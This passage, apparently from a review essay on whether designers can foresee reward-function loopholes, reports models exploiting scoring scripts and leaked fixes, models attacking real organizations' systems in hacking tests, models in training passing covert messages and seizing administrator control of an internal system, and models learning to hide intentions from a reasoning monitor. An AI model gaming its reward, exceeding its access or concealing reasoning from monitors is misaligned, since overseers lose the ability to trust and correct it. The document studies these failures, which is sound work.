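The team then deleted the copies it had found and protected the test files. It does not report whether it had searched for such copies before training. Related leaks were public knowledge, though. Gui cites reports from 2025 that models working on the benchmark SWE-bench had looked up fixes in the project's version history. Zhang and colleagues, whose model came out in February 2026, saw their own models do the same on a version of that benchmark. A designer who knew about the version history leaks would have reason to expect others, but would still have to think of checking the build folder.

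### How often models use ordinary weaknesses

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models used exploits, which anecdotes cannot show. The tasks involved processing data, investigating logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing files. They had honest solutions, and the models worked with ordinary programming tools. Thaman added no deliberate traps but followed common practice in the field by leaving some scoring scripts and background data where the models could find them. A program searched the record of each run for six types of exploit. Thaman checked 50 of the runs it flagged and found that 47 did contain exploits.

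Overall exploit rates ranged from zero for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model. DeepSeek trained V3 further mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 used exploits in 0.6 percent of cases (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6), compared with 13.9 percent for R1-Zero (10.0 to 18.5). The gap appeared in all four types of task. This is strong evidence that something in R1-Zero's later training encouraged exploits, but the two models' later training differed in more than the use of reinforcement learning, so the comparison cannot isolate that as the cause.

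Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits but the same opportunities to cheat. Every model cheated more often on these versions, including the two that had not cheated on the originals.

| Model | Standard tasks (%) | Harder tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
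| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The increase for each of the two Claude models is too small to be significant by itself, but all 13 models showed an increase, which is unlikely to be due to chance. A designer who sees no exploits when testing a model on easy tasks may therefore be too confident that there will be none on harder tasks.

These numbers measure how often models exploit weaknesses, not how often designers overlook them. Thaman knew about the weaknesses and wrote a list of exploit types to look for. When Thaman restricted file access, protected the scoring code and checked each step more strictly, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while success at the tasks hardly changed (83.2 against 82.8 percent). Designers who try to close ordinary loopholes can evidently close most of them. The remaining 0.8 percent is a lower bound, since the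 program can miss an exploit that fits none of its rules.

Closing the loophole does not stop models from looking for it. In 2026, Gui was building coding tasks for training and had no plan to study cheating. Gui read through attempts at the hardest tasks, expecting to see failures of reasoning, but found the models searching the version history for the fix that was later made to the project. Gui then chose 20 hard tasks from three large software projects and removed everything that could reveal the fix. The version history contained no later changes, the models had no internet access, and they could read the project but not alter it. Eight recent Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task three times.

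Nearly every model still went looking for the answer. On all but two of the tasks, at least one of the Chinese models searched in a way that Gui counts as cheating. The models typically tried to solve the problem first and turned to searching when they got stuck. They searched the version history, then the raw storage beneath it, and finally the rest of the computer. In one run, a model wrote that the set-up looked like a benchmark and that the fix might still be somewhere in the copied project. It found nothing and went back to solving the problem.

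Some of Gui's categories are broad. A programmer might look through installed libraries for innocent reasons, as Gui concedes for one task about a faulty build system. Claude Opus 4.8 made only one such search, during that task, and Gui takes this as a sign that Anthropic has fixed the problem in its recent models.

Other evidence makes that conclusion doubtful. Rogero reports that in June 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on the public benchmark SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model classified 63 percent of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The two studies used different tasks and set-ups, and in Gui's there was nothing to retrieve. But a designer who had seen only Gui's results would have had good reason to trust Claude Opus 4.8 and would have been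 badly wrong about how it behaved in Cursor's study.

### When the environment is not what its designers think

Anthropic's tests of hacking ability failed because of a false belief about the test environment. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and it did. In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which models had entered real organizations' systems. The same company had built the tests for Anthropic in all four. Somebody could have found the open connection by checking for it, but not by thinking about the objective.

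Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 records. The fourth, from January 2026, was discovered only in August, in records the first search had missed. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had written that their targets were simulated. In September, it concluded that the models had disregarded good evidence that the targets were real. Claude Mythos 5, for instance, kept attacking in reruns where researchers had made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic writes that its testing before release "did not anticipate" these incidents, because it had never included an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution.

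OpenAI took more than two months to notice that models in training were exploiting an internal system for managing software, according to Rogero. The models first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. OpenAI found out in early July 2026, when the activity crashed the system. The company removed the models' access, repaired the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

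### Unforeseen consequences of known exploits

In most of these cases the designers failed to foresee an exploit. Designers can also know about an exploit but fail to foresee how training on it will change the model's behaviour elsewhere. A designer can, at least in principle, find an exploit by studying the objective and the environment. Predicting how training on it will affect other behaviour also requires knowing how the model generalizes from what it has learned.

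OpenAI did not know that one of its training rewards favoured answers that mentioned goblins. It applied that reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, but as goblins became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the personality. OpenAI thinks that later training then reinforced the habit, because it reused answers that earlier models had written. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it identified the cause, and that model had the habit too, although it never offered the Nerdy personality.

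Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a loophole on purpose. Their task is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine some given numbers to reach a target. One file contains the puzzle and another contains the test, and the model can alter both. The researchers also score each answer against the original puzzle, which gives an exact definition of an exploit:

$$R_{\text{proxy}} = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad R_{\text{true}} = 0$$

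$R_{\text{proxy}}$ is 1 if the model's own copy of the test passes, and $R_{\text{true}}$ is 1 if the answer solves the puzzle. Training used $R_{\text{proxy}}$ and a small reward for correct formatting, but never $R_{\text{true}}$.

When researchers trained eight models on a puzzle task by reinforcement learning, only two learned to exploit its test. They then added a common preparatory step, fine-tuning on example solutions from a stronger model. That model, o4-mini, wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2 percent of these were exploits, since o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. Checking the solutions against the test could not remove the exploits, because an exploit passes the test by definition. The researchers used these examples to fine-tune the models that had not learned to cheat, then repeated the reinforcement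 learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96 percent of the puzzles. Others hardly changed, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

The researchers knew about the loophole because they had made it, and they still describe the influence of so few examples as surprising. The experiment used small models and a toy problem. But developers often filter training examples by whether they pass a test, and here that filter let through roughly 190 examples that had a large effect later.

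In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model in coding environments that Anthropic had used for its real models and that the researchers knew were exploitable. According to Rogero's summary, learning the exploits sharply increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. None of these is part of a reward for passing tests. The researchers were looking for such effects, so the study isn't evidence that they failed to foresee them, but it shows that a designer could know every exploit in an environment and still misjudge how dangerous it was to train there.

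Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. A developer who checked only conversations could have thought the problem was solved. Telling the model during training that exploits were acceptable worked better. Rogero notes that why this works is poorly understood and that later work has found gaps in the method.

Penalizing exploits can also have an unexpected result. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that when a model's reward depends on a monitor that reads its reasoning, the model can learn to hide its intentions while continuing to use exploits. The monitor then becomes part of the objective and has loopholes of its own. METR suggests using a monitor to find the exploit and then fixing the scoring function, without punishing the model.

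## What a collection of surprises can and cannot show

Many of the cases from artificial evolution and reinforcement learning became widely known through three collections. A single case can prove that a kind of loophole exists, but because the compilers were looking for striking stories, the collections are a poor basis for estimating how often designers miss one.

### How the collections were made

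Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution. They received more than 90 and picked what they call a "greatest hits" collection of 27 for the first version, in March 2018, and 32 for a later one. They sorted the first 27 into four groups. Two cover fitness functions that selected the wrong thing and bugs that evolution exploited, while the others cover results that beat expectations and results that resemble nature. Tom Ray, for instance, expected to spend years adjusting Tierra, a world of self-copying programs, before anything interesting happened, but complex ecologies with parasites evolved the first time it ran without crashing.

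Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind merged several older lists of specification gaming examples into one and takes new examples through an online form. The list started with 30 examples in April 2018 and had around 60 two years later. By October 2023 it had more than 70, according to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023). *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy saved in 2021 or later, has 62. Its sources range from journal articles to a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner rewarded it for speed and penalized it for hitting its bumper sensors. The vacuum learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back.

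The newest collection, by Dharna and colleagues, appeared in August 2026. The researchers involved told 16 of its 26 anecdotes for the first time, and the rest come from papers, interviews and other public accounts. At least five of the 26 involve no loophole. Three are about good strategies in Go, poker and simple repeated games, and one is about a quantum optics experiment. In the fifth, the language model Claude 3 Opus wrote that an out-of-place sentence about pizza toppings might be a test of its attention.

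Adding up the three totals would count some stories twice. In the saved copy of Krakovna's list, 14 of the 62 entries cite Lehman and colleagues. Lehman, Clune and Krakovna also all helped compile the 2026 collection.

### The missing numbers

None of the collections counts the objectives that worked as intended, so none gives a failure rate. Suppose designers train systems on $N$ objectives, a share $f$ of these lead to an exploit that the designers missed, and a share $r$ of those exploits reach a collection. The number of entries is then

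$$E = N f r.$$

If 70 exploits have been reported ($E = 70$) and one exploit in ten gets reported ($r = 0.1$), the failure rate $f$ is 10 percent if designers tried 7,000 objectives ($N$) and 0.1 percent if they tried 700,000. Nobody knows $N$ or $r$. Krakovna and colleagues write that their list demonstrates "the magnitude of the problem and the sheer number of ways" to game an objective. The list does show the number of ways, but the magnitude of the problem depends on how many objectives caused no trouble.

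Measuring foresight requires yet another number. If designers notice $A$ loopholes before training and miss $M$, the share they miss is

$$\frac{M}{A + M}.$$

A collection of surprises contains only the loopholes that designers missed. If a designer realizes while writing a reward that the system could collect the same points repeatedly, and caps the points, nothing odd happens and there is no story to send in. Even a complete collection would therefore make designers look as if they foresaw nothing.

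Dharna and colleagues' selection rule has a similar effect. They mostly leave out staged tests, in which researchers set up a situation to see whether a model will, for example, threaten or blackmail someone. That is sensible for a collection of surprises, but it leaves out correct predictions, because researchers who suspect a behaviour, test for it and then observe it have foreseen it.

The entries also contain little information about what anyone expected. The saved copy of Krakovna's list has columns for a description, the people involved and the sources, but none for the designers' predictions or for whether they had looked for loopholes. Some entries may not be failures of foresight. One concerns an agent that made a key reappear in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which may be an intentional feature of the game, according to a note in the entry. In another, a code change accidentally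 reversed the sign of a language model's reward, and the model learned to write obscene text. The designers' mistake was in the code rather than in predicting what their intended reward would encourage.

Collections are better evidence for claims that need only a few examples. A handful of well-documented cases can support Rogero's observation that exploits have become more sophisticated as models have become more capable. Rogero finds mixed results on whether more capable models use exploits more often, which is a question about rates.

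### Stories that nobody tells

The collections leave out many failures as well as successes. Lehman and colleagues write that researchers tend to see an exploit as a frustrating distraction from the question they were studying, so they fix the bug, run the experiment again, and usually publish only the final, successful experiments. Lehman and colleagues also write that experienced researchers in the field all know about such surprises, although the published literature rarely mentions them. For every amusing exploit in the collections, there may be dozens of dull ones that somebody patched and never reported.

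Other exploits go unreported because nobody notices them. This could easily have happened with the StarCraft agents that left the fighting to the game's own AI.

According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, most clear examples of exploited loopholes come from toy environments such as CoastRunners. Designers who work on a toy have little reason to spend a week looking for loopholes, since they can run the experiment and fix any problems. They might foresee far more if a failure had serious consequences.

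One of Dharna and colleagues' anecdotes suggests that high stakes do not always lead designers to foresee loopholes. DeepMind researchers and physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller for the magnets of a costly experimental fusion reactor. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which amazed the physicists, but it used coils meant for a different purpose and put a lot of strain on the machine. The physicists had always known not to use those coils that way, but nobody had written this into the task. They asked the team not to use the strategy again, so the team removed the controller's access to the coils and retrained it. This is a single case that became an anecdote because it was surprising, so it cannot show how often careful teams make such mistakes.

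### Why exploits look obvious afterwards

People tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know that it happened, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. Karl Sims, for example, rewarded simulated creatures for speed and got towers that fell over. Readers may well think that he should have seen this coming, but Lehman and colleagues ask them to resist that thought because of hindsight bias.

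The classic demonstration is an experiment that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975. Participants read a short account of an early nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group did not learn how the war ended, and each of the other four read that a different outcome had occurred. All participants then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account. Those who had not read an outcome gave a British victory an average probability of about 34 percent, while those who had read that the British won gave it about 57 percent. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were about 21 and 38 percent. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still gave the reported outcome too high a probability.

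Improbable Research's *Artificial Life Breeds Surprising Duh Moments for Its Programmers* (2018), a short notice about Lehman and colleagues' collection, shows hindsight bias in its title. A "duh moment" is when somebody realizes they missed something obvious. But most people who read these stories learn about the fitness function and the exploit in the same paragraph. Like Fischhoff's participants who already knew who had won, they are judging how obvious the outcome was after learning it.

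Hindsight can make an exploit seem more foreseeable than it was, but that doesn't mean the exploit was unforeseeable. In Fischhoff's study, hindsight inflated the probability people gave to a British victory, but people without hindsight still thought it was the most likely of the four outcomes. The collections can't show how foreseeable an exploit was because they have no equivalent of Fischhoff's first group, people who see the objective and the environment but not the result.

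Hindsight can also distort the designers' own memories. In another study from 1975, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union to estimate the chances of various events. When the students later recalled their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. If designers' memories work the same way, they should tend to forget how surprised they were, so those who still report surprise years later deserve some credence. But they were answering a request for surprising stories, which gave them a reason to exaggerate their surprise.

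### Kinds of exploit predicted in advance

Researchers described several classes of exploit before they had many examples. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau argued that a very intelligent agent that maximizes reward would alter its own inputs if it could. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that described a hypothetical cleaning robot disabling its own vision, also listed general sources of reward hacking. These included goals that the agent can observe only in part, learned reward functions that unusual inputs can fool, and agents that can tamper with whatever computes their reward.

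Later cases fit these classes well, but the people involved were still surprised. Mikayel Samvelyan, who had also worked on the StarCraft benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues about Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 project that used an evolutionary search to find many different prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. A second model scored each answer by how likely it was to be unsafe. The search found prompts that worked, but it also found prompts so strange that the second model labelled safe answers as unsafe. These useless prompts filled the archive until the team switched to a judge that compared answers with one another. Samvelyan calls what happened "a surprising twist", although the researchers were experts in fooling language models and the possibility of fooling a learned reward had been in print for eight years.

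Tampering with the reward followed a similar course. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues still illustrated it with hypothetical examples, such as a very advanced system that hijacks the computer it runs on and sets its own reward. They thought that an agent in a simulator sealed off from the outside world could not affect its task specification. DeepMind later built FunSearch, in which a language model writes programs to solve mathematical problems and an automatic evaluator runs and scores them. Alex Novikov, who worked on it, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch had found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and changed it to one that was easier to match. Novikov describes the models of the time as "very simple", whereas the 2020 example involved a very advanced system. Krakovna and colleagues had foreseen this kind of exploit, but not when or where it would appear.

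A known class is more useful if it comes with a test. By the late 1990s, researchers had seen several systems collect a small reward over and over. In 1998 a simulated bicycle received rewards for getting closer to a goal but no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles around the goal. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of shaping reward that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state $s$ of the environment a value $\Phi(s)$, and a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns the extra reward

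$$F(s, s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If later rewards count as much as earlier ones and the system returns to the state where it began, every value is added once and subtracted once, so the extra rewards add up to zero. Rewards of this form therefore cannot make circling worthwhile. The bicycle's reward does not cancel out in this way because the system is rewarded for moving towards the goal but not penalized for moving away.

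The CoastRunners score, which OpenAI used 17 years after the theorem appeared, also fails the theorem's test. The theorem gave designers a kind of foresight between general and specific. They could ask of each new environment whether the system could make a net gain by going in a circle, but they still had to know the environment to answer.

### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but only if a human operator didn't forbid the strike. He said the drone killed the operator for keeping it from earning points. After further training penalized killing the operator, the drone destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to send orders.

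News outlets around the world reported this as an experiment. The Air Force denied that any such simulation had taken place, and Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. He added that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to realize the outcome was plausible.

The story is some evidence of what people can foresee, though not of what AI systems do. Without training anything, someone worked out one way a simple objective could go wrong, and then another that would still work after the obvious fix. Krcah did worse with his jumping creatures, even though he had a real exploit to learn from.

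The comparison is unfair to Krcah, however. Whoever invented the drone story could choose an objective and an environment that suited the loophole, including a tower for the drone to attack. A designer has to find the loophole in an objective written for some other purpose. The drone story also doesn't say whether strikes without approval earn points. If they don't, the drone gains nothing by killing the operator, and designers who wanted the operator to have final approval might well have written the rule that way. No optimizer ever ran on the objective, so nobody can say whether the prediction was correct.

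### Expectations recorded before the result

Few researchers have published their expectations before seeing their results. The hide-and-seek team's predictions are unusually detailed, but they came out with the results. Some expectations that researchers recalled afterward are at least precise enough to check. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that searched for ways to entangle particles of light. He supplied every component it could use and assumed that they could produce at most $3 \times 3 = 9$ dimensions of entanglement. A week later the program had found a design with ten, using a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn did not know. He welcomed the surprise because he wanted more complex entanglement.

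A survey from 2025 avoids the problem of memory. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues had trained language models to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. The trained models then sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, for instance that AI should enslave humans. The team called this emergent misalignment. Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in among other plausible ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the models' hostility to humans and their mentions of Hitler.

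This design largely rules out hindsight bias, because the respondents did not know which results had occurred. Their task was also easier than a designer's, since they only had to judge a result that somebody else had written down. People who find an outcome surprising when they read it would probably not have thought of it unprompted. But the team asked about a result that had already surprised them, so the survey cannot show how well researchers predict ordinary experiments. The survey also does not concern a loophole. The training worked as intended on code, and the surprise was how far its effects spread, as with OpenAI's goblins.

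Lehman and colleagues suggested in 2018 surveying researchers in their field about how often they are surprised. A log of predictions would be better, because a laboratory that recorded its predictions for every training run, including runs where nothing went wrong, could count both the loopholes it foresaw and those it missed. It could also use the log to test Lehman and colleagues' impression that experienced researchers develop better intuitions, although even they sometimes get comical results when they first try a new simulation.

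## Experiments on people who write reward functions

Collections of surprises leave out the objectives that worked. Researchers can avoid this by asking many people to write a reward function for the same task and checking every answer. Several studies have done so since 2023. Another study checked published reward functions for self-driving cars.

### A small grid with food and water

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning a simple task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a small grid for 200 steps, and its goal is to not be hungry on as many of them as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another. Eating keeps hunger away for one step, and the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. On every step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty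 until it drinks. The best plan is to drink, walk to the food, eat until thirst returns (after about ten steps on average), then walk back to the water.

Participants wrote the reward function by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The table shows a correct answer, which gives a reward of 1 for every step without hunger, next to the answers of two participants whom Booth and colleagues call P25 and P23.

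| State of the agent | A correct answer | P25 | P23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All the learning algorithms on offer could learn from the simple answer, but 97 percent of participants added shaping rewards anyway.

Each session lasted an hour. Participants also chose the learning algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. They could watch an agent move, see where it spent its time and follow a graph of how many steps it had gone without hunger. On average they tried about four reward functions. Those whose final agents ranked in the top ten earned a small bonus. The task was easier than a test of pure foresight, because participants could see how agents behaved under a reward function and change it before they submitted.

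Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward function and counted the steps the agent spent without hunger. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 percent of the reward functions led to the right behaviour, compared with 47 percent when the two were in opposite corners. So 16 of the 30 participants (53 percent) submitted a reward function that failed in at least one layout. Given the small sample, the failure rate among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 36 to 70 percent. A weak learning algorithm cannot explain the failures, because the researchers computed the policies directly instead of training an agent.

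The layout changed at random with each new agent, which may help explain why participants missed the problem. Four of the 12 possible layouts put food and water in opposite corners. If all layouts were equally likely, someone who trained three agents had about a 30 percent chance, $(2/3)^3$, of never seeing any of those four.

### Judging single states instead of totals

Participants spoke aloud as they worked, and the experimenter took notes. Their reasoning was therefore recorded before they knew how their reward functions would perform, so hindsight could not have affected it. Most (83 percent) decided how good it was to be in each state and set the rewards to match. One participant, P25, reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and being only hungry was better than being only thirsty.

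As a ranking of single moments this is sensible, since an agent that isn't thirsty can at least go and eat. But reinforcement learning maximizes the sum of rewards over the whole run, and P25's numbers add up badly. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.3 a step. Suppose it walks to food nine steps away instead, the longest distance on the smaller of the two grids in the study. It earns 0.3 on each step of the way there, 1 on each of about ten steps of eating, and −1 on each of the nine steps back, when it is hungry and thirsty:

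$$\frac{9 \times 0.3 + 10 \times 1 - 9 \times 1}{9 + 10 + 9} = \frac{3.7}{28} \approx 0.13 \text{ a step.}$$

That trip is the best case. The agent has only a 39 percent chance ($0.9^9$) of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty, and if it becomes thirsty on the way, it has to turn back without eating. Under P25's reward function, the best policy is to drink until time runs out.

P23's reward function fails more narrowly. Drinking forever earns about 0.5 a step. With food three steps away, the shortest distance on that grid, a successful trip earns

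$$\frac{3 \times 0.5 + 10 \times 1 - 3 \times 0.05}{3 + 10 + 3} \approx 0.71 \text{ a step,}$$

so eating wins. With food nine steps away, the same sum gives 0.50, which is no better than drinking even if the trip succeeds, and most trips of that length don't. The function therefore works when food and water are close together and fails when they are far apart.

During the session, P23 warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the agent would "accumulate positive rewards at the water instead of searching for food". This counts as specific foresight because P23 named the mechanism. Yet P23's own function gives a reward of 0.5 for exactly that state. Booth and colleagues do not say whether the remark came before or after P23 settled on those numbers. If it came before, P23 foresaw the loophole and still left it open, perhaps because P23 did not specify how large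 a reward would be too large.

Only 30 percent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate or that it matters how often the agent visits a state. The two percentages add up to more than 100, so at least four people must have both ranked single states and thought about totals. Booth and colleagues consider the neglect of totals the main cause of the faulty reward functions. People who haven't studied the subject probably make the same mistake. Booth and colleagues cite earlier work by two members of their team, Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, in which untrained people who rewarded a learning agent by hand were similarly short-sighted.

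In Hungry Thirsty, a designer has to work out how much reward each repeating cycle of behaviour earns per step. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem suggests checking whether a system can make a net gain by going in a circle, but that is not enough here because the right behaviour is also a circle, from water to food and back.

Trial and error also led some participants away from good reward functions. P20 tried one that did well in later tests with a widely used learning algorithm, where agents were not hungry for an average of about 138,000 of a million training steps. P20 then submitted a different one, for which the average was about 1,000 steps with the same algorithm. Booth and colleagues found that 15 of 22 participants had tried a reward function that clearly beat their final choice with at least one standard algorithm. They call this overfitting, because participants had tuned their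 reward functions to the particular algorithm and settings they were using.

The study has clear limits. All but one of the participants were students (17 doctoral, five master's and seven undergraduate), and they had an hour to work, with little at stake. Only four of the first 12, who worked on a larger grid, wrote a reward function that worked in opposite corners, compared with ten of the 18 on the smaller grid. The study also used only one task, which was unusually easy in one respect because the intended goal could go straight into the reward function. Few people who want a robot to drive well or a chatbot to be helpful can do that.

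Booth and colleagues also surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two universities, all of whom had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two had refined their latest one by trial and error, and seven of the 24 (29 percent) had seen an agent exploit a loophole in it. That figure leaves out loopholes that nobody noticed, but it could also overstate the problem, because people who had had trouble with rewards may have been more willing to answer.

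### Published rewards for self-driving cars

Researchers have usually spent far more than an hour on a reward function they publish. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most from leading conferences and journals. They studied ten closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details, and had enough information to calculate returns for nine.

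"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compared how nine published reward functions score two outcomes: a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, or it never leaves its parking space. Nearly anyone would choose the second, but seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return.

A designer can easily write a reward function that ranks a crash above staying parked. Suppose a car earns 100 points for completing a trip, in proportion to the distance covered, and nothing for staying parked. If the penalty for a crash is 30, a car that crashes halfway still earns $50 - 30 = 20$, more than it would earn parked. With a penalty of 100, the same drive would earn −50, less than staying parked.

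The right order is not enough, however, because driving always carries some risk. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated the point at which a reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked. If $p$ is the chance of arriving safely and every failed trip ends in a crash halfway, that point is where

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrives}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crashes}),$$

with $G$ standing for the return. With the penalty of 100, this becomes $0 = 100p - 50(1-p)$, so $p$ is one third. The car scores better by driving than by staying parked whenever it has more than a one in three chance of arriving. If trips are ten kilometres long, that allows one crash for every ten kilometres of driving.

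The same equation shows how large the penalty should be. Let $C$ be the penalty, $d$ the length of a trip and $K$ the distance a car should be able to drive per crash before driving is worth the risk. Then

$$C = 50 + 100\,\frac{p}{1-p} \quad\text{and}\quad K = \left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac12\right)d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad C = 100\,\frac{K}{d}.$$

The penalty for a crash should equal the reward the car would earn over the distance it should cover between crashes. If a ten-kilometre trip earns 100 and the standard is one crash per 100,000 kilometres, the penalty should be one million. A penalty of 1,000 would be a thousand times too small, though a designer might think it severe because it is ten times the reward for a trip.

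Knox and colleagues compared the nine indifference points with rough estimates of how often American drivers crash. Even under the most cautious of the nine, driving could score better than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The calculations also add up rewards without discounting later ones, although nearly all the papers discounted them during training.

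Cars trained on these reward functions did not necessarily crash on purpose, because a car that can arrive safely still scores best by arriving. Knox and colleagues found no blatantly catastrophic exploits in the papers. They suspect that the designers had removed any through trial and error, since all eight teams that described their methods had adjusted the reward until the car drove well enough. The flaw matters when a car has to weigh speed against risk, or when a road is so dangerous that the car should not set out, so a designer who only watches trained cars in ordinary traffic might never notice it.

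Some low penalties may also have been deliberate. A car that has barely learned to steer will crash often, and a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge the problem but recommend starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty as training proceeds. A low penalty intended as a temporary aid is not a failure of foresight, but it is hard to tell from the papers which penalties were intended that way. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, eight clearly used shaping rewards, and none of these explicitly separated them from the reward for the task itself.

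### Other tasks and other people

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing foresight alone, because its participants never saw an agent trained on the rewards they wrote. All 11 had advanced degrees and used reinforcement learning at work or in research. They set the weights of eight ready-made reward terms for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. They watched 15 pairs of video clips, each marked with the clip an expert preferred, and could see the return every clip earned under their current weights.

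Five participants had only this information and made an average of 50 adjustments each. Agents trained on their final reward functions landed on the pad in 20 percent of attempts on average, with a standard error of 20 percentage points. With five participants, those figures are possible only if one person's reward function worked almost every time and the other four almost never worked. The other six participants also saw a single score for how well their numbers matched the expert's preferences, and their agents landed in 63 percent of attempts.

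These groups are tiny, and a failed landing doesn't prove that the reward had a loophole, since an agent may also learn badly from a sound reward. The participants were not students doing a class exercise, though. Practitioners also have trouble judging reward functions that somebody else wrote. An earlier study, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), found that practitioners without help picked the better of two finished reward functions for Hungry Thirsty only 65 percent of the time.

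In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 409 untrained people recruited online to program a simulated household robot for jobs such as delivering coffee or clearing toys out of the kitchen. One group gave the robot only goals, and the computer worked out which actions would achieve them. About 60 percent of their programs worked. A second group also had to list the relevant actions and facts about the house, and 51 percent of their programs worked. A third group wrote step-by-step instructions, and 72 percent of their programs worked.

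Step-by-step instructions presumably helped because people could follow in their heads what the robot would do. Many people who wrote goals seem to have wanted to do the same. Among participants whose goals failed, 34 percent had listed every step of the job as a separate goal instead of stating the result they wanted. Another 20 percent had written a goal that contradicted the intended result from the robot's point of view. The robot could sense only the room it was in and remembered nothing, so a goal about another room might not mean what its author thought.

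Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, found a similar confusion between steps and results. They showed 15 people videos of a robot or a self-driving car and asked them to write both a goal and a reward function that would produce the behaviour shown. The reward functions were wrong 53 percent of the time and the goals 82 percent. Many people listed "the robot is holding the suitcase" as a goal, although the robot had put the suitcase down by the end. The researchers then showed a small new group videos that marked which facts had stopped being true. In that group, 33 percent of the reward functions and 27 percent of the goals were wrong.

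That 53 percent matches Booth and colleagues' figure by coincidence. Rani and colleagues chose tasks in which the agent could not get stuck in a loop, so no participant could make a mistake like P25's. Their participants mostly had trouble describing what they had just watched.

### Rewards written by language models

Designers can now have a language model write a reward function as code. A program trains a policy on that function, and the model revises the code based on the results. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, an October 2026 study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares such systems on standard robot simulations. The researchers score the trained policies with each simulation's reference reward, which the language model cannot see.

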